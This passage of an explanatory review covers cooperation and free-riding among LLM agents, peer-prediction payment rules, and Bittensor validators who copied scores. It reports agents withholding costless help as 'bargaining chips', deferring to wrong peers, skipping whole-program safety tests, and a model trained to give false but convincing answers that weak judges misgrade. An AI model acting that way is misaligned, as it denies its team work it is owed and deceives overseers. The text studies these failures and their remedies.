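A larger comparison did not find that reasoning models cooperate less. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six games. On a scale from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), reasoning versions scored 0.02 higher than others, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.11. Scores differed far more between games. Play was close to the group's best in 64% of cases when the lowest effort set everyone's payoff, but in only 2.4% of cases in a public goods game. Large groups of people usually fail at the lowest-effort game. Copies of one model may find it easier because they tend to make the same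 choice.

Some newer models contribute even when nobody can benefit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, or 20 per agent, the agents lost their savings with a probability that the researchers varied. When that probability was zero, contributing only reduced the contributor's savings, yet Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B contributed about 20 units per agent, and Grok 4.20 contributed 37. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing.

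The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but replacing such phrases with neutral ones changed little. Huynh and colleagues then told agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, contributions fell from 18.0 to 0.3 for Claude, from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 18.1 to 4.8 for Qwen, but Grok still gave 36.7. How much a model contributes may therefore reflect the goal it assumes when the prompt doesn't give it one, including in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the selfish goal, and they didn't test a prompt that asked agents to maximize the group's payoff.

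Even with the selfish goal, most models did not weigh the size of the risk. At a 10% risk, an agent that pays nothing ends up with 36 units on average if the group fails, compared with 20 if everyone pays an equal share. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20. Under the original prompt, both usually picked the better option when the researchers asked in separate calls, but their play hardly changed. Strong risk aversion could explain paying at a 10% risk, but not paying when there is no risk.

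The models adjusted to generous partners. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution from about 20 to 10.5 when the other five agents were copies of Grok. Qwen's low contributions looked more like a fixed pattern than a response to its partners. It usually paid 2 units a round and nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed the money. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

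Models' choices in games are also an uncertain guide to how well they work in teams. Kumar and colleagues had the same 41 models analyse data and write scientific reports in teams. Models that tried harder in the lowest-effort game wrote slightly more accurate reports. But models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete ones, after adjusting for their behaviour in the other games and their general ability. Each standard deviation increase in giving was associated with a drop of 0.05 in accuracy and 0.27 in completeness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues present the games as a way to screen models for teamwork, but these mixed results make it hard to say which behaviour to look for.

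### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could help another by sending a copy of any piece for free. They prompted every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%.

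To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, which showed that it could ask for information and complete tasks. It reached only 15% when a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, calling one piece "a great bargaining chip".

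Groups of o3 agents completed about a fifth as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro groups but sent roughly twice as many messages, about 1,000 per game, so they were not trying to save effort. They seem to have treated the cooperative task as a negotiation. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, and a three-step instruction to ask, send and submit raised it by 83%.

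Withholding is a less convincing diagnosis for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests. If withholding were its main problem, better requests should not have lowered the group's output so much.

### Agreeing with peers who are wrong

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether the mention of peers stops a model from working out an answer. The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The 22,500 trials combined three models, 100 text items from each of three benchmarks, and 25 arrangements of peers.

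The prompt told the model that named peers, such as Claude or Gemini, would review its answer, but these peers did not exist. The task was to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered through a computer log. Every prompt had a wrong code at the start. When the prompt named two or more reviewers, it also said that they had all agreed on the wrong code.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the background text came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The models never attempted GAIA's own questions, so these are not GAIA scores.

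| Reviewers named in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| One, with no stated opinion | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Two, agreeing on the wrong code | 43% | 59% | 100% |
| Three, agreeing on the wrong code | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Five, agreeing on the wrong code | 53% | 76% | 100% |

Shehata and Li call the effect "cognitive loafing", but their loafing rate is how often a model adopts the wrong code. None of their measures counts the tokens it used. A model could adopt the code to avoid the search, or do the search and then defer to the reviewers.

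Several results suggest deference. With background text from SWE-bench, a set of software problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% when two reviewers agreed on the wrong code. A second model graded GPT-5.4's written reasoning from 1 (no facts from the log) to 5 (all three facts), and the average was 3.4. Since correct answers could score at most 5, the wrong ones must have averaged at least about 2.9. GPT-5.4 had therefore often done part of the search before giving the reviewers' answer. Its reasoning on the GAIA items is less informative, because it wrote down almost no facts there even when it worked alone and answered everything correctly.

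The order of the names also mattered. In one case, swapping two reviewers' names raised accuracy from 37% to 61%, although the search required the same work. Adding reviewers beyond two did not generally lower accuracy, though a decline might be expected if each extra peer gave the model another reason to leave the work to others. This comparison is rough because the larger groups also contained different mixtures of reviewers.

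With background text from Multi-Challenge, a set of conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% when the prompt named a single reviewer with no opinion. The model adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those trials, and in about two thirds it gave neither that code nor the right one. This could be loafing, with the model leaving the search to the reviewer, or the model may have responded to the background conversation instead.

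The reviewers were always wrong when they agreed, so the experiment cannot show how the models respond to reliable peers. A model that is saving effort should also write less when its peers agree on the right code. Adding a condition in which the reviewers agree on the right code, and counting tokens, would help distinguish loafing from conformity.

Models also accept answers from real partners too readily. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave pairs of agents different information about tasks that one agent could solve alone. Across 11 models, pairs lost performance partly because agents accepted their partner's answer without questioning or rechecking it. More capable models lost less performance.

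### Checks that nobody runs

Output per agent can fall as a group grows even if no agent works less, because copies of a model can make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how the useful output of a debate grows with the number of models, N. They fitted a curve on which output per agent is N^(t − 1) and found that t was at most 0.13, so four models together produce at most 4^0.13, or about 1.2, times as much as one. The same formula gives 2.0 to 3.5 times for groups of four people. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe the resemblance to human groups as structural, not as evidence of social loafing.

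*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of missing work. The researchers asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

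Teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than one Mythos agent alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behavior alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor predictor of how its teams will do on another.

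Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Mythos teams did each of these less often than a single agent, even though nine agents had more chances. Across all five models, the gap on the sepsis task averaged 24 points, and adjusting for these behaviours reduced it to 4. The adjustment may overstate how much of the gap the behaviours explain, because the model labelling the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

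Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing low effort on real work, but the agents may not have been avoiding work. The manager had given each coder one module, and no agent had the job of testing the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assignment is often sensible.

Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close it either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Putting one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, helped more. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone, teams matched single agents on the sepsis task. The same combination nearly closed the gap on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

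### Noticing and covering for a bad teammate

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tests whether members of a team notice when one of them misbehaves. Four copies of GPT-5.4 mini had 180 seconds to prepare soups in a simulated kitchen, chatting as they worked. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, one player had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. The misbehavior was disruption rather than low effort. Depending on the episode, the player broke its promises, took over other players' jobs or left ingredients in inconvenient places.

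The other players named the bad player in 88% to 97% of episodes, depending on the type of misbehaviour, but they had more trouble saying what was wrong. At least one message both named the player and described the problem in 61% of episodes with broken promises, but in only 31% with misplaced ingredients. When an ingredient was misplaced, players saw that it was missing but not that someone had put it in the wrong place several steps earlier, and they often just repeated the same request.

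Teams recovered most clearly from broken promises, and Heo and colleagues attribute this to messages that combined a name with a diagnosis. With broken promises, episodes with such a message averaged 6.4 soups, compared with 5.9 for all episodes in which someone named the player. This evidence is only a correlation, and a problem that is easy to describe may also be easier to work around.

Hidden instructions fixed the bad player's behaviour, so its teammates could only work around it. In nearly half of the correcting messages from episodes with broken promises, the speaker said it would change its own plan, for example by serving the soup itself. The experiment therefore tests how a team covers for a bad member, whereas punishment in a public goods game can make a free-rider contribute.

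The researchers also compared two instructions for the other players. The milder one was to point out delays and question the relevant teammate, and the stronger one was to identify who was responsible and say so directly.

| Bad player's behaviour | Soups with the milder instruction | Soups with the stronger instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No bad player | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
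| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger instruction helped against the two most damaging kinds of misbehaviour, but it led teams with no bad player to make 3 fewer soups, a drop of 37.5%. In their chat logs, players blamed one another for ordinary delays, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Teams with a player who misplaced ingredients made 2.1 more soups under the stronger instruction. If these differences hold in general, the instruction raises average output across these two kinds of team only when more than about 59% of them have a player who misplaces ingredients.

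## Reviewers paid for agreeing with one another

The kitchen teams noticed a bad player because ingredients went missing. People who review essays, code or a model's answers often have no such evidence, and whoever pays them may not know the correct verdict either. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for this situation, in which each reviewer's pay depends on how their report compares with others' reports on the same item. Reviewers have to report separately, since a reviewer who could copy another's report would match it without doing any work.

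### Paying for plain agreement

The simplest rule is the one from the earlier example of two reviewers, who each earn 1 when their reports match. Suppose now that 80% of the items are good, that a reviewer who reads an item judges it correctly 90% of the time, and that reading subtracts 0.05 from the reviewer's payoff. If both read, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

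0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Each then nets 0.77. A careful reviewer reports "good" for 74% of the items (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so a partner who says "good" without reading matches that often and nets 0.74. Honest effort is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both reviewers always saying "good", which again nets each of them 1.

If flaws are rare, honest effort is not an equilibrium. Suppose 95% of the items are good. When a reviewer judges an item to be bad, an equally careful partner has only a 36% chance of also reporting "bad". The reviewer is more likely to match the partner by reporting "good", so the designer doesn't learn about the flaw.

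A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy. If two reviewers are honest and equally accurate, 82% agreement implies that each is right 90% of the time. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2016) uses this calculation to adjust workers' pay when the correct answers are unknown. For two reviewers who always say "good", the calculation would give an accuracy of 100%.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

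Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for blind agreement by having each reviewer judge several items. A reviewer's score on a shared item is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ, minus the rate at which the two reviewers' reports match across unrelated items. The designer finds that rate by comparing one reviewer's report on one item with the other's report on a different item.

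Two reviewers who always say "good" match on every item, whether shared or unrelated, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who toss coins also average 0. Two careful reviewers each say "good" 74% of the time, so they match on unrelated items with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615. They match on shared items 82% of the time, so their expected score is 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205, or 0.155 after subtracting 0.05 for the effort of reading.

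More generally, if a fraction h of the items is good and the two reviewers are right with probabilities p and q, each has an expected score of

2h(1 − h)(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The score shrinks when one verdict is rare. If 95% of the items are good, careful reviewers earn only 0.061 before subtracting the effort of reading, so a designer looking for rare flaws has to offer larger payments.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium has a higher expected score than the one with full effort and honest reports, as long as reviewers treat all their items alike. In the one other equilibrium that ties with it, everyone reads carefully and then reports the opposite of what they found. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky.

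Joint shirking also remains an equilibrium. If a reviewer's partner tosses a coin, q is 0.5 and the formula gives zero however carefully the reviewer reads, so reading would only add effort. But this is now a failure to coordinate, as in the minimum-effort game, because both reviewers would gain if they both moved to honest effort. In the example, reading is worthwhile if the chance that the partner also reads is above 0.05/0.205, or about 24%. Multiplying every score by ten lowers that threshold to 2.4%.

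Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that a few trusted reviewers can rule out joint shirking. If the payments are large enough and a reviewer has any chance of being paired with someone who always works and reports honestly, shirking by everyone else is not an equilibrium. The payments must be larger when trusted reviewers are scarce. If they make up 1% of partners and are right 90% of the time, reading raises a reviewer's expected score by only 0.002 when everyone else shirks. The designer would have to multiply the payments by more than 24 to cover a reading cost of 0.05.

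### An online game with candy

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online game with 1,988 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. The workers played children who had all visited the same house on Halloween. The house had a mix of M&M's and gummy bears, and the share of M&M's was equally likely to be 20% or 70%. Each child secretly received one candy. A clown then asked each child which kind it was, and paid the children according to how their claims compared.

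In four of the five treatments, players stayed in groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could not talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player received a fixed dollar plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

In the first treatment, a player's pay depended on whether their claim matched that of a randomly chosen groupmate. The player earned $1.50 if both said M&M's, $1.20 if both said gummy bears, and $0.10 or $0.30 if the claims differed. If everyone was honest, each player could expect to earn $0.91 a round. The second treatment paid $1.50 for either kind of match and $0.10 for a mismatch.

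The next two treatments made blind agreement less attractive by putting players in groups of four and basing each player's pay on all the others' claims. In the third treatment, each player earned $0.80 if everyone made the same claim, but any one of them could earn $0.90 by switching. It was still an equilibrium for three players to make one claim and the fourth to make another. In the fourth treatment, unanimous claims paid only $0.15, while honesty paid an expected $0.50. Players in the fifth treatment played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

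A single claim does not reveal a player's strategy, because someone who has M&M's and says so may be honest or may claim M&M's every time. The researchers therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each player follows an unseen strategy and occasionally switches to another. Each strategy had two probabilities: the chance of claiming M&M's when holding them and the chance of claiming them when holding gummy bears. An honest player would have probabilities of 1 and 0, and one who always claimed M&M's would have 1 and 1.

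For each treatment, the researchers estimated the four strategies that best explained the claims, without specifying them in advance. In the first treatment, one strategy was 0.99 and 0.04, which is nearly honest, and another was 1.00 and 0.99. They then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies. A simpler method, which checked whether players' claims fitted one equilibrium from some round to the end, gave almost the same results.

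| Treatment | Games in an uninformative equilibrium by the end | Games in the honest equilibrium by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching on M&M's pays most | 46%, all claiming M&M's | About 5% |
| 2. Both kinds of match pay the same | 36%, all claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
| 3. Unanimity is not an equilibrium | Under 5%, split three against one | None |
| 4. Unanimity pays very little | Under 2%, all claiming M&M's | None |

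In the first treatment, only 8% of groups started with every player claiming M&M's. Players in the second treatment had no financial reason to prefer one candy, but 55% of the candies were gummy bears, so honest players would have seen gummy bears claimed more often. Some said afterwards that they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears.

The third treatment discouraged blind agreement but did not make players honest. More than half of them used a strategy close to making claims at random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand. With flat pay, two thirds of the players were honest in every round.

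The experiment shows that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other. It is weaker evidence about effort, because players learned what candy they had without doing any work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and that keeping the same groups together may have affected play. Flat pay did well in a task where honesty was the easiest choice, but it would give a reviewer no financial reason to read a long essay. Players with flat pay also never saw anyone else's claims, so they differed from the other groups in more than the payment rule. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that players saw only the payoffs and heard nothing about the honest equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would encourage people to tell the truth.

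### Later rules and tests with people

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule handles only two possible verdicts. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends it to more while keeping an expected payment of zero for reviewers who make no effort. Other rules make honest reporting the best choice for a reviewer who has already formed an opinion, but *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) points out that they may not give reviewers enough reason to do the work of forming one.

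Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, studied reviewers who have finer impressions than "good" or "bad" and gradually adjust to one another. In one of their examples, quality averages 0 and reviewers are supposed to say "good" when their impression is above 0.1. A reviewer whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that a partner's is above 0.1, so if it is paid simply for agreeing, it does better to say "bad". Once reviewers just above 0.1 do this, the threshold in effect rises to, say, 0.13, and those just above the new threshold face the same choice. This continues until everyone says "bad" about everything.

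Frongillo and colleagues found that under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, such uninformative equilibria are unstable in many conditions, so small departures from them grow. Reviewers may still drift to a different standard from the one the designer announced. But the model ignores the effort reviewing takes, and in the example above, reading is worthwhile only if there is at least a 24% chance that the reviewer's partner is working hard.

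Tests with people have been less encouraging than the theory. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 payment rules and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak. In many experiments, researchers told participants that honesty would maximise their earnings but did not explain the rule. This reliably made answers more accurate, but it tests whether people believe the statement, which may be false if others are not honest.

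A later version of Lehmann's review describes two studies that did explain the basic features of one rule, the Peer Truth Serum, to students grading each other's work and to paid online workers. In both studies, the rule improved the data slightly but significantly, although it is unclear whether the participants understood it.

In the most relevant experiment in the review, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants had to work out which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one. They could guess at once or draw a marble from the true box as a clue, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. One group received flat pay, another bet on what other participants would report, and a third bet on the correct answer. People who bet on their peers' reports did more of the extra tasks than those with flat pay, but fewer than those who bet on the correct answer. More effort led to more accurate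 guesses. In a separate study, however, a very similar rule made reports no more truthful than flat pay did.

These results fit the candy experiment if the value of peer prediction depends on the task. Flat pay may be enough when an honest report takes no effort, and peer comparison then gives people a reason to look for a report that pays more than the honest one. But if honest reporting takes work, peer comparison can motivate people to do that work, which flat pay does not.

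### Checking some reports against known answers

Reviewers can also coordinate on something they notice without reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of an essay's length or formatting. Suppose half of the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and both reviewers call only the long ones good. They agree on every shared essay but on only half of the unrelated pairs. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice what careful reviewers earn.

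Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that no rule can entirely remove this problem if it uses only the reviewers' own reports and needs no prior knowledge of how those reports are distributed. Under any such rule, there are situations in which all the reviewers would be better off coordinating on a feature that takes no effort to observe, such as length. The designer cannot tell from the reports alone whether they reflect quality or length.

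A teacher could instead grade a random sample of the essays and pay reviewers for agreeing with those grades. Reviewers whose reports go unchecked receive a fixed amount. Suppose the teacher is always right and scores checked reports by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, acting as the partner. A checked report then has an expected score of 0.256 if the reviewer read the essay carefully and 0 if the reviewer didn't read it. If the teacher checks at least 0.05/0.256 of the reports, or about 20%, reading is the best choice whatever the other reviewers do.

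Using peer comparison to set the pay for unchecked reports increases the number of checks the teacher needs. If all the other reviewers judge by length, a reviewer who reads honestly would lose 0.5 on every unchecked report. In this example, reviewers earn more by all reading honestly than by all judging by length only if the teacher checks more than about 63% of the reports. The teacher would have to check about 73% to make a lone reviewer stop judging by length while the others continue.

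Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that checks with fixed pay never need more checking than the combined schemes they examined, which included almost all the known rules that work without prior knowledge. They required honest effort to be the best-paid equilibrium. A designer who only requires it to be one of several equilibria may not need any checks. In earlier work by two of the researchers, a peer-grading system based on checks worked well over three years of a large class, which suggests that checks are practical.

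Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful for large crowds. The disagreement is partly about the size of the payments. Multiplying the payments in the example by 20 lowers the share that the teacher must check from 20% to 1%. Raising payments this much is easy if they are points or a training reward, but not if they are wages.

Checks may also require experts who cost much more than ordinary reviewers. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a scale for judging whether peer comparison is worth using in such cases. A peer-comparison rule scores 1 if it does as well as a checking scheme that has every correct answer, and 0 if it does no better than that scheme with none.

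### Scoring language models with a small model

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models that write long answers, where exact matches are rare. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert, then estimates the probability of one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer served as the clue receives

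log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

Suppose the expert gives the other answer a probability of 2% without the clue and 8% with it. The score is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. If the clue lowers the probability to 1%, the score is −0.69. Real answers are hundreds of words long and have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same. Subtracting the log probability without the clue works like the subtraction in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, because a participant earns nothing for helping to predict what the expert would have predicted anyway.

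The expert can be much weaker than the participants. In the training experiment, it had only 135 million parameters, while the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model about 60 times as large. The researchers told one copy to give false but convincing answers. They ranked the answers to each question by score and collected 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. They then took a copy they had trained to deceive and trained it to prefer the high-scoring answers. This restored most of the accuracy lost to the deceptive training, without using any correct answers.

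The usual alternative is to have a model judge each answer directly, here on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on these grades worked less well, even with a judge of 7 billion parameters. When deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its grades were worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The researchers suggest that a weak expert cannot solve the problem itself and so relies more on the clue, which widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers.

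Detecting deception is different from detecting mistakes. The researchers also measured how well the scores correlated with whether answers were correct, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters as participants.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
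| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better than judging with small models but worse with large ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to receive higher peer prediction scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. That explains only part of the shortfall, since a normally distributed score that perfectly separated two equal groups would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. Averaged over subjects, peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02).

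The researchers proved that honest answers form an equilibrium in which every participant's expected score is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The proof assumes that each participant already has one private answer to report, so it leaves out the effort of finding a good answer and the shared clues that take little effort to find, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not address collusion.

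The number of deceptive participants ranged from one to three out of four. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Even then, a participant scored higher on average by answering honestly than deceptively if the others' answers stayed the same.

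This is only a partial test of coordination. The deceptive models had the same instructions, but they did not coordinate their answers or adjust to one another's scores. The training experiment also used a fixed set of answers, whereas the candy players reached their uninformative equilibria by responding to each other over many rounds. The participants also had no reason to save effort. A researcher could test for that by training several models repeatedly on one another's scores, with a penalty for each token, and checking whether their answers became shorter and more alike while the scores stayed high.

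## Validators on the Bittensor network who copied scores

Bittensor is a blockchain network made up of subnets, each a separate market for one AI service. In each subnet, miners supply the service, and validators test and score the miners. The network pays validators partly for agreeing with one another, in a tradable currency called TAO. Miners and validators are programs that people and firms run for profit. The validators that stopped evaluating miners and copied scores instead did so because their operators had found copying profitable, not because training had changed the programs.

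Miners received 41% of newly issued TAO, validators another 41%, and subnet owners 18% (Lui and Sun, *Bittensor Protocol*, 2025). Inference Labs' *Proof of Weights* (2024) puts the total for miners and validators at 5,904 TAO a day, so validators split about 2,950. Harder work by validators does not make this pool larger. A validator's share depends on its scores and on its stake, which is the TAO that it and its backers have committed to it. By default, the validator keeps 18% of what its backers earn.

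### How scores become payments

About every 72 minutes, the network turns scores into payments, following rules described in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. For each miner, the network finds the stake-weighted median, which is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded. It reduces any score above the median to the median and leaves lower scores unchanged.

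The remaining scores, weighted by stake, determine each miner's share of the miners' pool. Each validator also has a "bond" with each miner, equal to the fraction of the miner's stake-weighted score that came from that validator. The network calculates a validator's share of the validators' pool by multiplying each of the validator's bonds by the corresponding miner's share of the miners' pool, then adding the results.

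Bonds adjust gradually, but if scores stay the same for long enough, a validator's pay under the settings in force in 2024 is proportional to its stake times the total score it has left after the cuts. The table shows this for two miners, X and Y, and four validators with equal stakes.

| Validator | Score for X | Score for Y | Total left after cuts | Share of validators' pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
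| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 23.7% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 26.3% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 23.7% |
| Copier | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 26.3% |

The medians are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. A loses 0.1 of its score for Y, and C loses 0.1 of its score for X. The copier loses nothing, so it earns 11% more than A or C without testing either miner. Even if only A judged the miners correctly, it would still earn less than the copier.

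B does as well as the copier here, but with dozens of miners, an honest validator is unlikely to match every median. A copier can calculate them all from the published scores. The copier's advantage depends on how much the honest validators disagree. If they typically had 0.99 left after the cuts instead of 0.9, the copier would earn only 1% more than they would.

### Why operators copied

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the Opentensor Foundation, models validation as a repeated game. In each round, a validator decides whether to evaluate the miners, at a cost, and then reports scores. It learns the miners' quality only if it evaluates them. It can see the scores that all validators reported in past rounds, but not which validators evaluated the miners. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a validator maximizes its pay for a single round by reporting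 the consensus scores. It does not establish which strategy is best over many rounds.

Copying was also a validator's best response when the others copied. If every validator resubmitted the last consensus, the scores would never change and no validator would lose anything to the cuts. A validator that evaluated the miners and reported a change in their quality would only reduce its own pay. The incentive therefore favoured low effort whether or not the other validators worked.

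In practice, copiers generally had the highest returns in 2024, according to Taostats' *Are parent hotkeys the new Weight copying?*. That September, Bittensor began letting validators lend their stake to another validator, which would do the evaluation for a fee. Many copiers lent out part of their stake, found that they earned less, and went back to copying. Taostats runs a validator that charges such fees, so this finding went against its commercial interest.

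Some new validators had another reason to copy scores. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that miners on some subnets ignored requests from validators with little stake, so those validators could not evaluate miners properly until they attracted backers. They needed good returns to attract backers, and copying produced those returns.

### Hiding scores until they are out of date

Opentensor could have tried to detect and penalize copiers, but its paper shows why this is difficult. If two validators' scores follow similar paths over time, each may look like a delayed copy of the other. An honest validator with a slow connection can also seem to be copying.

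Opentensor instead proposed commit-reveal, which keeps new scores secret for a set time. Each validator submits a hash, a short code calculated from its scores and a random number. Nobody can recover the scores from the hash. Without the random number, identical scores would have the same hash, so a copier could recognize scores it had seen before. Later, the validator reveals the scores and the random number, and the network checks that they produce the same hash. A later version, launched in December 2024, encrypts the scores so that the network can open them automatically when the set time ends.

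Hiding scores works only if the miners' relative quality changes while the scores are hidden. The paper's proof uses an example in which quality switches at random between two states, so old scores are wrong half the time. If wrong scores reduce a validator's pay by 10, copying reduces it by 5 on average, so evaluation is worthwhile if it costs less than 5. But if quality changed in only one round out of 20, copying would reduce the validator's pay by only 0.5 on average.

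Opentensor tested the idea with about two days of real scores from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added a simulated copier that held 5% of each subnet's stake and always submitted the most recently published consensus. It then compared the copier's pay per unit of stake with the median validator's.

| Time that scores had to stay hidden for the copier to earn less than the median | Number of subnets |
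|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 10.8 hours | 9 |
| 13.2 to 22.8 hours | 6 |
| No tested time was long enough | 10 |

Hiding scores failed on subnets 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 20, 21, 26, 28 and 29. Where it worked, the effect was small. Even on the five subnets where the paper reports the clearest success, the copier earned 95% as much as the median validator. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a separate summary of the research by Liu, Yu and Steeves, reports that hiding scores for up to 18 hours reduced the copier's relative pay by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

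A 5% loss gives backers a reason to leave, but may not persuade the operator to stop copying. If the operator stopped validating and backed a typical validator instead, it would keep only 82% of the pay on its stake after the standard fee. The copier's pay stayed above that level on every subnet. The 5% figure also leaves out the cost of evaluating miners, so the operator still comes out ahead by copying if evaluation would have cost more than 5% of its pay.

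The simulation had only one copier, and its stake was too small to control the median. If copiers held more than half of the stake, their old scores would become the new consensus, and hiding scores would not reduce their pay. Very few copiers might be needed for this, because Lui and Sun found that in over half of Bittensor's subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Hiding scores therefore gives a validator a reason to work only if the validators that hold most of the stake are working too.

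Hiding scores also makes miners wait longer to find out how well they are doing. Opentensor advised owners who hide scores to give new miners more time before the network can remove them for poor results. As late as March 2026, some subnets could not use commit-reveal, according to a developer's comment in HudsonGraeme's discussion thread *Proof of Weights* (2024). The developer did not name them, but said a planned version would solve the problem by letting owners choose a future block or another condition for revealing scores.

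### Larger penalties and proof of work done

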